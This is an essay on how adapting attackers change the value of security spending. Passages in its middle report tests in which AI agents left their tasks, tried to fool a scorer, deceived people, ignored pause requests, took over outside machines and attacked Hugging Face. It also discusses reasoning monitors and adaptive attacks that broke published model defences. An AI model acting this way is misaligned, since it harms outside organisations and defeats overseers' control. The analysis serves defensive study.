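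Harder targets do cost much more to attack. Users pay for a model by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. At that pace, raising the success rate from 30% to 50% would take 13 times as many tokens. Protection that makes a target harder therefore multiplies the attacker's cost, but a 13-fold increase would raise the cost of a $10 attack to only $130.

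An agent can also start where an earlier one stopped. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made against the same target. In the AISI incident, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. An owner who cleans up only partly after a break-in may therefore make the next one cheaper for the attacker.

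### A wider range of skills

Narrow skills kept many American card counterfeiters from switching to online fraud, but AI agents are less specialised. Sperisen and colleagues gave people eight hours to work on a set of hacking challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Even participants with some background in security almost never solved the harder ones. In 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with instructions that contained no real security knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

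Those challenges test one skill at a time. A real intrusion combines many, so AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in spring 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. It could not finish a second network that imitated industrial controls. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May the best result on the company network had risen to 6 of 10 attempts, and a model had finished the industrial network in 3 of 10.

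The agent in the AISI incident also changed its type of attack. Its task was technical, but it tried to deceive people, and failed. Terrorists made a similar change when they switched from hijacking to kidnapping, but they had to plan a new kind of operation, whereas the agent needed no new equipment or accomplices.

All of these skills work through a computer. The tests provide no evidence that an AI agent could do physical tasks such as cutting through a fence, so they are of little use for predicting displacement between physical targets.

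Defenders also can't rely on AI agents' limited skill to hold them back, because that skill is growing so fast. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. At that rate, the length grows eightfold in about 14 months. An engineer planning a flood wall can assume the river will stay roughly the same for thirty years, but someone buying protection against AI agents can't assume that next year's agents will be as limited as this year's.

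### Many attempts at once

A terrorist group has a limited number of people, so attacking one site usually means leaving another alone, whereas one operator can run thousands of copies of an AI agent. OpenAI concluded from its incident that organisations should stop assuming that one person's attention or ability to coordinate limits an attack.

Repeated attempts change the value of protection in a way that is easy to get wrong. Suppose an attempt on an unprotected system works 30% of the time, as in AISI's first results, and protection cuts that to 3%. The protection has a benefit–cost ratio of 6 if the attacker tries once. If attempts are independent and the loss can happen only once, the ratio changes as follows:

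| Attempts | Chance of a breach without protection | Chance of a breach with protection | Benefit–cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 6 |
| 10 | 97% | 26% | 16 |
| 30 | almost 100% | 60% | 9 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 95% | 1 |

Protection is more valuable against a moderately persistent attacker, because there is more loss to prevent, but a very persistent attacker gets through anyway. The last row understates the protection's value if a defender notices the first few failures and blocks the rest, or if copies of one model keep failing for the same reason.

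Large numbers of agents also weaken displacement. If there are enough agents to try every site, a wall at one site can't deflect them to another, so each wall keeps its full value to society, as in the earlier case of ten sites that each had their own attackers.

A real campaign has already had this breadth, though humans directed it. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, discusses an operation that Anthropic attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used a model to run most of the intrusion against roughly 30 organisations.

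Coordination can still be a problem for large groups of agents. In the OpenAI incident, some agents divided up the work and passed on what they had learned, while others blocked each other's progress and ignored requests to pause. METR found that together they achieved things no single agent could have. But by July 13 they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

### Nothing like the fear of arrest

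Fear of arrest keeps many thieves close to home, but nobody can imprison an AI agent. Its operator can shut it down, but that prospect deters the agent only if it acts to keep itself running. In the OpenAI incident, some agents instead ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances at the test in order to gain information for the others. Some looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

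The low walls in the earlier example deterred an attacker who wouldn't attack for less than $50 million of damage. An agent whose next attempt costs $10 and carries no personal risk has almost no such threshold.

The agents tried harder because they expected a defence that didn't exist. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the codes, and they spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort. The attacker in Zhuang and Bier's model responds similarly, doubling the effort when a valuable target gains protection.

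Developers can also change what an AI attacker is inclined to do, which police can't do with thieves. Some agents read the messages about Hugging Face, described the activity as unethical and declined to join. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. This is strong evidence that ordinary use is much safer than the test. It is less reassuring about a rogue agent, which by definition has escaped the control of whoever would supply those instructions. Good training makes an agent less likely to go rogue, but it doesn't restrain an agent whose training has already failed.

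Shutting down an AI model can also be more complete than arresting a burglar, which leaves other burglars free. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. But the operator has to notice in time. An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages in late May, and on June 27 staff who responded to an alert advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company began shutting the test down only after another alert on July 19. AISI ended its runs within an hour of its alert, but the unsanctioned activity had already lasted about three days.

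### Money and computing power

The need for computing power is the obstacle most likely to hold back a rogue agent. In both incidents, the agents ran on machines their operators provided. When many of OpenAI's runs ended early on July 12, the attack lost all the main coordinators METR had identified, and activity dropped sharply. An agent cut off from its developer would have to buy, steal or borrow machines to run on.

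In late 2025 AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in copying themselves to other computers under real-world conditions. That judgement predates the models in the July incidents, so it may no longer hold. OpenAI's agents took over a machine that a customer was renting from another cloud company and used it as a base. But sending traffic through a machine takes far less computing power than running a copy of a large model on it, so the incident is weak evidence that a model could now sustain itself.

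Single attempts are cheap, but collective campaigns produce a great deal of work. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of AI credits, provided by OpenAI, mainly to analyse the messages and some 1,300 records of agents' runs. Someone has to pay for activity on that scale, whether or not they notice the expense.

Cost can also deter attacks on ordinary targets. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that cost matters most to groups with little money that attack many systems and don't need to succeed every time. Suppose an attempt costs $10, one in a hundred works, and each success earns $1,500. Each success costs $1,000 on average, so the attacks are profitable. Protection that halves the success rate raises that cost to $2,000, which is more than a success earns, so the attacks stop. The same protection would not deter an attacker who expects to gain $1 million. A rogue agent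 that had to earn money for its computing power would face the same calculation as any other poor attacker.

### If both sides invest more

Defenders can use the same AI models, but whether that cancels the attackers' gains depends on more than which side spends more. In the contest over many points of entry described earlier, only the ratio of the two budgets matters, so the defender's chance of success stays the same if both budgets grow tenfold. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the total also matters. In its models of ground invasions and software attacks, growing investment by both sides favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

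The software case is easy to reproduce in simplified form. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share p of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed:

**Flaws the attacker can use = 100 × p × (1 − p)**

If the attacker and the defender each find 10% of 100 flaws, the attacker has 9 that the defender hasn't fixed. That number rises to 25 when each finds half. It falls with further searching, because the attacker then mostly finds flaws that the defender has already fixed.

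| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The last column shows why defenders may wait a long time for the benefit. If one flaw is enough to get in, the weakest-link problem means that defenders gain little until both sides have found nearly all the flaws. A defender with several independent layers of protection would benefit sooner, because the attacker would need a flaw in each layer.

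Recent evidence supports the argument's premise that searching is getting cheaper for defenders too. AISI's search of its own systems used less than £1,000 worth of tokens. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how models can help harden systems and detect threats, and *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, reports on a trial of such models in the government's own defences. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations that AI would expose those that had neglected their security. But The Record quotes him as saying that the models' ability to find flaws "can ultimately be a good thing for our cyber security".

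The weaker premise is that defenders fix what they find. AISI's search of its own systems was cheap, but it needed its most experienced engineers to separate the serious reports from the noise. If defenders manage to fix only a share q of the flaws they find before an attacker arrives, the formula becomes 100 × p × (1 − q × p). When q is 80%, the number of usable flaws peaks at about 31 and then falls, but not below 20, however hard both sides search. When q is half or less, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker.

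For many organisations q is probably low. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can, or very soon will, use AI agents to exploit many systems whose owners haven't installed available fixes. Somebody on the defending side has already found the flaws in those systems. New software also brings new flaws, so there are always more to find. A large company that repairs its systems within hours could plausibly be in Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage. A small firm or a local hospital with one overworked technician is more likely to be in the earlier stage, where extra investment on both sides makes things worse.

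Defenders can also use AI to watch other AI. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not using them on the test that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That estimate comes from replaying a fixed record, and agents that knew about the monitors might have behaved differently. Fixed tests have misled developers before. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences of language models by adapting their attacks to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

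### What has happened and what is conjecture

AI agents have left their assigned tasks, attacked real organisations and cooperated without permission. In most cases they used routes that people had left open, such as unrestricted internet access or publicly posted login details. OpenAI's agents also found and exploited previously unknown flaws, so closing the obvious routes would not have been a complete defence.

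Both incidents happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI and AISI had switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by the intended route. OpenAI calls its own incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. But it is hard to dismiss either incident as a fluke when two organisations with strong reasons to be careful had them in the same month.

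Nobody has observed a rogue AI agent run a sustained campaign against a society that was defending itself. Such an agent would need to maintain its supply of computing power, keep operating after being discovered and pursue a goal that lasted beyond any single task. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and their attacks ended when their runs did or when somebody cut off their access.

The simulated networks don't settle the question either. They had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. AISI wants future tests to include defenders who detect intruders and respond, as do Sperisen and colleagues. Those tests would also be the first good opportunity to measure displacement, since researchers could protect only some of the targets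 and record where the agents went.

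## Which protective spending keeps its value against an adversary that adapts?

Until researchers run such tests, planners have to buy protection without knowing what share of blocked attacks will move elsewhere. That share matters much less for measures that cover every target of their kind, reduce the damage wherever an attack lands, make defenses hard to predict, prevent enough storm damage to justify their cost, or reduce the attacker's capacity to attack. Attackers can get around most of these measures, but doing so is usually harder than moving to the next site.

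### Covering every target of a kind

In the ten-site example, walls saved nothing until the last site had one. A rule that requires protection at every site at once avoids the period when only some sites are protected. A building code does this for new buildings, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing one new office block over another.

But building codes usually don't apply to existing buildings. If a town replaces 1% of its buildings a year, a new code will have reached only about a quarter of them after 30 years. Those stronger buildings still reduce storm losses, because each one suffers less damage whether or not its neighbours are stronger too. However, an attacker who can tell old buildings from new ones can target the three-quarters built before the code.

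Software can reach full coverage much faster. Most programs contain open-source components, which are free to use and often maintained by volunteers. A flaw in a popular component is present in every program that uses it. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives Heartbleed and Log4Shell as examples. The maintainer can also correct such a flaw once and protect everyone who installs the correction.

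A repair programme can also get most of the benefit by starting with the most widespread flaws. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced 832 flaws in Java components to 44,450 cases in which another project depended on the flawed component. The most widespread tenth of the flaws accounted for 72% of the cases.

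According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the company found a flaw in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six entrants registered to break into Firefox withdrew, and nobody succeeded. Presumably several of them relied on that flaw and had no time to find another, but an attacker without a deadline would have kept looking.

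### More flaws found than fixed

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began large programmes that use AI to find flaws in shared software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview and scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to an Anthropic survey reported in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

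Repairs to the open-source projects have been much slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck made from Anthropic's public records. By early November the programme had produced 37,966 findings. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 5,100 distinct flaws, and they had fixed 217, or about 4%. Garrity's previous count, which VulnCheck published, was 202 fixes.

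Garrity compares the fixes with all 37,966 findings, which gives a fix rate below 1%. That comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic's staff had not yet checked most of the findings. Anthropic also warned in May that its count leaves out repairs that maintainers make without a public notice. These uncounted repairs probably don't explain the whole gap between findings and fixes, though, since some maintainers had asked the company to slow down while they designed patches.

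False alarms add to maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

OpenAI's programme gives maintainers more help. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check each finding before they report it, then help to write and test the patch. The firm's running count, *Issues found*, lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases and 466 fixes that maintainers have accepted, or 23%. That share is consistent with labour being the bottleneck. However, the programmes' figures can't be compared fairly, because the programmes count reports differently and a large part of the Trail of Bits list concerns a single network tool, Scapy.

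The return on security spending depends on whether it goes to finding flaws or fixing them. In the earlier formula for the flaws an attacker can use, a scanner that only finds flaws raises p, the share of flaws each side discovers. Engineers who write patches raise q, the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix in time. When q is half or less, more searching by both sides helps the attacker, so the next dollar is probably better spent on engineers.

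### How long a repair takes to reach users

A software fix protects nobody until users install it. *Original Sin of npm* examines the delay in installing fixes in JavaScript packages, and Hasan and colleagues examine it in Java projects. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) covers the telecoms company Verizon's annual data breach report, which includes figures from 13,000 organisations.

| Step | Time | Source |
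|---|---|---|
| First flawed release to repair, JavaScript packages | 59 months (median) | *Original Sin of npm* (2026) |
| Patching a serious bug that Mythos Preview found | Two weeks (average) | Anthropic |
| Repaired release to adoption, Java projects with automatic update requests | 10.4 days (median) | Hasan and colleagues |
| The same, without automation | 110.6 days (median) | Hasan and colleagues |
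| Full patching of a flaw within an organisation | 43 days (median) | Help Net Security |

Several of these figures are probably too low. When Anthropic gave its two-week average, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported, so the average did not yet include the slower repairs. Hasan and colleagues could date adoption in only 1,677 of their 44,450 cases, so their medians leave out projects that never updated.

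Automation may be a cheap way to cut the delay, and teams used it for only 8.5% of the adoptions. The teams that use it may also be more careful in other ways, so switching it on elsewhere might save less than 100 days.

Organisations are also taking longer to fix flaws, with the median rising from 32 days to 43 in a year. Help Net Security reports that organisations had fully fixed 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as already used by attackers, down from 38%.

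Attackers need much less time. Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council. Publishing a repair thus also shows attackers where to look. If 90 of 100 firms install it promptly, criminals who attack every firm they can reach lose 90% of their victims, but an attacker who needs only one victim still has ten firms to choose from.

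This puts companies that find flaws in a difficult position. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes. Anthropic's reason is that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. That makes each repair more valuable, since fixing a flaw that no attacker would have found prevents no harm. But Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch comes out, down from 45. If organisations take a median of 43 days to install a patch, cutting the delay from 45 days to 30 means that fewer than half will have installed it when the details are published.

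Faster updating also carries a risk. Attackers can put harmful code into updates, and a firm that installs every update within hours would receive the harmful ones just as quickly. The Atlantic Council describes self-replicating malicious packages that spread through open-source registries in September 2025 and June 2026.

### Reducing the damage wherever the blow falls

Suppose the government in the ten-site example spends $10 million on spare equipment and a crew that can quickly restore any one site. The loss from an attack falls from $100 million to $40 million. With one attack every ten years, that saves an average of $6 million a year, or $120 million in present value, for a benefit–cost ratio of 12. The attacker gains nothing by switching to another site, because the crew can restore whichever site is attacked.

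The mobile crew's benefit–cost ratio is still 12 if there are a hundred sites. Walls at all hundred would cost $300 million and save $180 million, so a mobile crew is worth buying for a long list of targets even though walls are not.

A repair crew that can restore one site is of limited use when attacks take down three on the same night. Zhuang and Bier prove that an attacker who likes to gamble on large losses may strike two targets together even if neither would be worth attacking alone. They suggest this may help explain why the September 11 terrorists chose four targets. A hurricane can also overwhelm a crew by damaging many sites at once, so planners need to decide how many simultaneous losses the crew should be able to handle.

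Backups apply the same idea to data. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt the victim's files and demand money for the key. A victim with a recent copy can restore the files without paying. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, and 69% of the ransomware victims didn't pay, according to Help Net Security. Those figures don't show how much backups helped, because victims may have had other reasons not to pay.

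Ransomware groups have adapted to backups. They commonly look for copies on the victim's network and delete or encrypt them before locking everything else, so CISA advises organisations to keep a copy offline. If a backup saves $8 million per attack when it survives, but attackers destroy it half the time, it saves $4 million on average, and a static benefit–cost ratio of 6 falls to 3.

An offline backup keeps more of its value because an intruder can't reach it through the network. It may be a few days old, so the victim could still lose some work. It also doesn't stop a group that can't profit from encryption from threatening to publish stolen files instead.

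### Keeping the attacker guessing

Los Angeles International Airport has more entrances and terminals than its police can guard at once. In 2007 the airport police began using ARMOR, a program from the University of Southern California, to schedule road checkpoints and dog patrols. ARMOR chooses times and places at random, but gives more weight to the places where an attack would do the most harm.

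A small example shows why the weights matter. Suppose one patrol covers two terminals and stops any attack where it is present. An unstopped attack would do $100 million of damage at terminal A and $50 million at terminal B. If the patrol always stands at A, the attacker strikes B and does $50 million of damage. Choosing the terminal by coin toss each day is no better on average, because the attacker can strike A with an even chance of doing $100 million of damage, an expected loss of $50 million.

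The best schedule puts the patrol at A on two days out of three, chosen at random. The expected damage is then $33 million at either terminal, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. In a static analysis, a patrol at A saves $100 million per attack. Against an attacker who adapts, it saves $50 million if it never moves and $67 million if it follows the random schedule, so a static benefit–cost ratio of 6 falls to 3 for the fixed patrol and 4 for the random one.

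Secrecy of this kind is compatible with the earlier result that a government usually does at least as well by revealing its defences, if the police publish the odds and hide each day's draw. An attacker who knows the odds also knows that both terminals are poor targets, and may give up.

Disclosing defenses helps a defender most when protection is cheap. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) finds that a side with a large enough cost advantage prefers to move first because that deters its opponent completely. A defender without that advantage has more reason to keep the attacker uncertain.

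Hidden car trackers in the United States similarly left thieves unsure which cars had them. Defenders could go beyond hiding their protections and mislead attackers about what each target is worth, an idea Zhuang and Bier mention but leave to future research.

Random patrols work only if the attacker has to commit before seeing where the patrol is. Someone who can watch an airport terminal until the officers leave can attack then, however random the schedule is. Failure also has to carry a serious penalty. A terrorist caught by the patrol doesn't get another chance, but an AI agent testing a randomly monitored network may be able to try again for $10.

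The attack record can't show whether the Los Angeles system works, because attacks on any one airport are so rare that Los Angeles would probably go a decade without one even if it didn't have the system. The case for random patrols therefore rests mainly on theory, unlike the case for hidden trackers, which is based on thousands of thefts.

### Protection that already pays against storms

An all-hazards measure reduces losses from natural events, accidents and attacks, so it earns part of its return even if nobody attacks. For example, a standby generator keeps a hospital running whether a storm or a saboteur has cut the power.

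Suppose the generator costs $1 million and saves $2 million in storm losses over its life. Nothing an attacker does will change the weather, so the hospital should buy it even if it proves useless against attacks. Its full return, using the earlier displacement correction, is:

**Total ratio = natural-hazard ratio + static attack ratio × (1 − d × r)**

As before, d is the share of blocked attacks that move, and r is the harm a moved attack does relative to the harm averted. If a static analysis of attacks adds 0.5 to the benefit–cost ratio, the total is 2.5 when no attacks move and 2 when they all move and do as much harm elsewhere. The natural-hazard ratio is therefore the minimum for the total.

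The total can fall below the floor if moved attacks do more harm than the ones the measure averted. If every attack moves and does twice as much harm, the total falls to 1.5. The hospital's generator would stop being worth its cost to society only if moved attacks did more than three times as much harm. That is hard to imagine for a basement generator, which few attackers will notice, but more plausible for conspicuous fortifications around a minor target.

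Attackers can also turn some equipment against its owner. If an operator can open a floodgate over the internet, an intruder may be able to as well. The gate's benefit–cost ratio for storms leaves out the flood an intruder could cause, so it isn't a reliable lower bound on the gate's value until the owner has dealt with that risk.

A measure has this floor only to the extent that it reduces losses from natural hazards. The returns of two to five dollars per dollar spent on well-chosen flood and wind projects are not evidence for the value of bollards, guards or firewalls. If such a measure doesn't reduce natural losses, its whole return depends on what attackers do, and it is a mistake to cite NIBS's six-to-one ratio in its favour.

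Even a genuine all-hazards measure can cost too much. In a model by Hausken and colleagues, a defender can buy protection against disasters, protection against terrorism, or combined protection against both, while the terrorist chooses how hard to attack. If combined protection is cheap enough, the defender relies on it. As its price rises, the defender adds whichever specialised kind is more cost-effective. Once a combined unit costs more than the two specialised units together, the defender stops buying it. For example, if storm protection costs $2 million a unit and attack protection costs $1 million, the defender would not pay $3.5 million for a combined unit.

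All-hazards programmes have been narrower in practice than the name suggests. Zhuang and Bier noted in 2007 that these programmes tended to concentrate more on emergency response than on prevention. They also thought that the US Department of Homeland Security might have overemphasised terrorism relative to natural disasters.

### Leaving the attacker with less to attack with

Imprisoning an attacker prevents him from attacking any site, whereas guarding one site may divert him to another. Seizing weapons or money has a similar effect to imprisonment. Suppose that in the ten-site example, intelligence work costing $10 million halves the number of attacks, from one every ten years to one every twenty. This saves $5 million a year, which has a present value of $100 million, so the benefit–cost ratio is 10. As with the repair crew, the ratio is the same for a hundred sites.

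Zhuang and Bier also raise the possibility of paying attackers to stop. People who were never a threat might then pose as attackers to collect the money, so the government could require claimants to surrender their weapons. They say the idea needs more work. One difficulty is that a group could spend the payment on new weapons.

Attackers who lose one supplier can look for another. Ransomware groups, for example, can buy access to a network from brokers who sell stolen passwords, as Help Net Security describes. Suppose the police shut down a broker who provided 60% of the groups' access. A static estimate would predict 60% fewer attacks. If the groups replace two-thirds of the lost access through other brokers, attacks fall by only 20%, and a static benefit–cost ratio of 6 becomes 2. Benefit–cost estimates need the same correction here as when attackers switch targets.

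A group without a password broker can also break in by exploiting software flaws. In Verizon's 2026 report, this overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the report's 19 years. Police action against brokers will therefore achieve more where organisations also install their patches. Help Net Security blames the change on slow patching, so it isn't evidence that better password security pushed attackers towards software flaws.

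The return also depends on how quickly attackers can rebuild. If an analyst assumes that closing a broker will reduce attacks for a year, but the groups recover in three months, the estimated benefit–cost ratio is four times its true value. Attacking capacity is most worthwhile when it is scarce and slow to replace, which may be true of an experienced bomb-maker but not of a list of stolen passwords. For a rogue AI agent, the scarce resource is probably computing power.

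## How can defence be valued when nobody knows the attack rate?

The examples so far assume a known attack rate, usually one attack every ten years. Planners who face terrorists or rogue AI agents don't know the rate and have nothing like river-gauge records to estimate it from.

At the request of Congress, a committee of outside experts examined how the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) estimates risk. Its report, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), judged the department's models of floods, hurricanes and earthquakes to be near the state of the art. It found that none of DHS's other methods were yet adequate for making decisions, because nobody had tested whether their results were valid and reliable.

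### Why the flood models passed

DHS treats risk as a combination of threat, vulnerability and consequence. For a flood, an analyst multiplies the yearly chance that the river reaches a given height, the chance that the levee fails at that height, and the damage if it does. Analysts estimate the first number from river records and the second from engineering models. After a real flood, they can compare the predicted damage with the actual damage. The National Research Council notes that even mature risk assessments are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten, but flood analysts know roughly how large their error may be.

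There are few data on terrorism, and the three numbers depend on one another because attackers respond to protection. The National Research Council warns that multiplying separate estimates therefore misses both displacement and deterrence, as a static ratio does.

Some natural hazards also lack data. A large earthquake near the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers could breach many kilometres of fragile levees, let in salt water and interrupt much of the Los Angeles region's water supply for up to nine months. No such disaster has ever happened, so there is no record from which to calculate its probability. But an earthquake, unlike an attacker, doesn't choose the weakest levee, so an estimate of its probability doesn't have to change whenever engineers strengthen one.

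Some of the DHS methods also looked far more precise than they were. In a demonstration with made-up data for central Chicago, an index of protection rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after security improvements, and DHS presented this as a 31.06% decrease in vulnerability. The committee noted that if each score were accurate only to within 20%, the true level of protection could have been higher before the improvements than after them.

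FEMA dealt with the unknown attack rate by giving it little weight. In most of its risk-based security grants, threat counted for 20% of the score and consequences for 80%, and FEMA assumed that every applicant was equally vulnerable. Population dominated the consequence score, so the formula distributed money roughly by population. This method is simple and hard to manipulate, but it can't show whether the money prevents any attacks.

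The committee recommended that DHS consider replacing fixed attack probabilities with models in which attackers respond. It also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters into a single measure of risk, though it was more hopeful about comparing ways to protect a particular set of assets against both. The hospital generator discussed earlier is an example. Only its return against storms comes from tested models, so an analyst should report the storm and attack returns separately as well as their sum.

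### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis avoids having to estimate the attack rate. The analyst works out how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to repay its cost, and leaves the reader to judge whether that is plausible:

**Required yearly probability = yearly cost / (loss × share prevented)**

The $3 million wall from the earlier examples costs about $150,000 a year over its life. It prevents 90% of a $100 million loss, so it breaks even if the yearly chance of an attack on that site is about 0.17%, or one in 600. An official who can't say whether the true chance is 1% or 5% can still approve the wall, because both are well above 0.17%.

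The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart made the best-known use of this method. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), they put the increase in annual US domestic counter-terrorism spending after September 2001 at $75 billion, and assumed that the extra money halved the risk. The table shows how many attacks a year there would have to be, without any security measures, for the extra spending to break even.

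| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 |
| Atomic bomb at a major port | $1 trillion | 0.15 |
| Atomic bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | 0.03 |

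Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase in spending was probably too large. They count 54 cases in the twelve years after September 2001 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, with 19 deaths in total. Even if all 54 would otherwise have done as much damage as the Boston bombing, the total would have been $27 billion, about a third of one year's extra spending.

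The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed loss. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), Mueller and Stewart say that the spending would be justified only if there were at least 1,667 attacks a year like the car bombing attempted in Times Square in 2010. That number implies a loss of about $100 million per attack, but their other article puts the loss from such a bomb at roughly $500 million. The higher loss would lower the threshold to about 333 attacks a year, which is still almost one a day, so the conclusion holds with either figure.

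It is less secure when people disagree about how likely the largest attacks are. Mueller and Stewart cite the political scientist Graham Allison, who judged in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not, which implies a chance of at least 6.7% a year. The break-even probability is 3% for a bomb at Grand Central Station, so anyone who shared Allison's view could have defended the spending. For a bomb at a port it is 15%, so the same view might not have been enough to justify the spending. Mueller and Stewart consider the chance of nuclear terrorism vanishingly small. They add that someone who fears it should pay to keep track of nuclear material, because most other security measures would do little against an atomic bomb.

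Smaller programmes are easier to justify. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counter-terrorism. If that removed 90% of the risk, it would break even if an attack the size of September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that some readers will find this plausible.

Break-even analysis calculates how high the attack rate would have to be without protection to justify the spending, but we can observe only the rate with protection. A supporter of the $75 billion in spending can therefore argue that attacks are rare because the spending works. Mueller and Stewart reply that there were also few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new security was in place. That is some evidence against the argument, though the public was also unusually alert in those months.

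The method also needs an estimate of what share of the loss a measure prevents, which depends on how attackers respond. Mueller and Stewart think that a dedicated terrorist would have little trouble finding another target. If so, the attack rate needed to justify guards at a particular building is higher than it would be if attackers did not switch targets. Stewart (2023), in *Risk and decision-making for extreme events*, cites an estimate from his earlier work with Mueller that US counter-terrorism costs 5 to 75 times as much as it saves. But the formula he recommends takes the attack probability and the reduction in risk as inputs, so the analyst has to account for attackers' responses when estimating them.

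### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Mueller and Stewart find that hardened cockpit doors are a cost-effective defence against hijacking and that air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights, clearly are not. Air marshals and airport full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's whole counter-terrorism programme, but Mueller and Stewart judge that the two reduce risk very little beyond what cheaper measures achieve.

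The next dollar spent on security can prevent less harm than the average dollar already spent, because existing measures have already reduced the risk. Suppose that locked doors and passengers who fight back already prevent 90% of the harm from hijacking. Even marshals who never failed could prevent only the remaining 10%, so to break even they would need a hijacking rate ten times as high as if they were the only protection. Mueller and Stewart cite a similar RAND finding for shopping centres, where reports of suspicious packages reduced risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrances, which is costly and inconvenient, reduced it by only 15%.

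If every airliner has a hardened door, a hijacker gains nothing by changing flights, though attackers can still switch to a missile or a bomb in the luggage.

Ordinary people respond to security too, which can raise its cost. Stewart cites an estimate that delays at US airports caused 500 or more extra road deaths a year because some travellers drove instead of flying. At $7.5 million per life, those deaths cost at least $3.75 billion a year, more than the FBI's entire counter-terrorism budget. A full break-even calculation would include them in the cost of airport screening.

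### Separating deterrence from protection

A single figure for the share prevented does not show how a measure works. Researchers at CREATE, a University of Southern California centre that studies the risks and economics of terrorism, divide the benefit into three parts. Deterrence lowers the chance of an attempt, better protection lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence reduction limits the harm if it does. They applied this method to measures against portable missiles that terrorists could fire at airliners.

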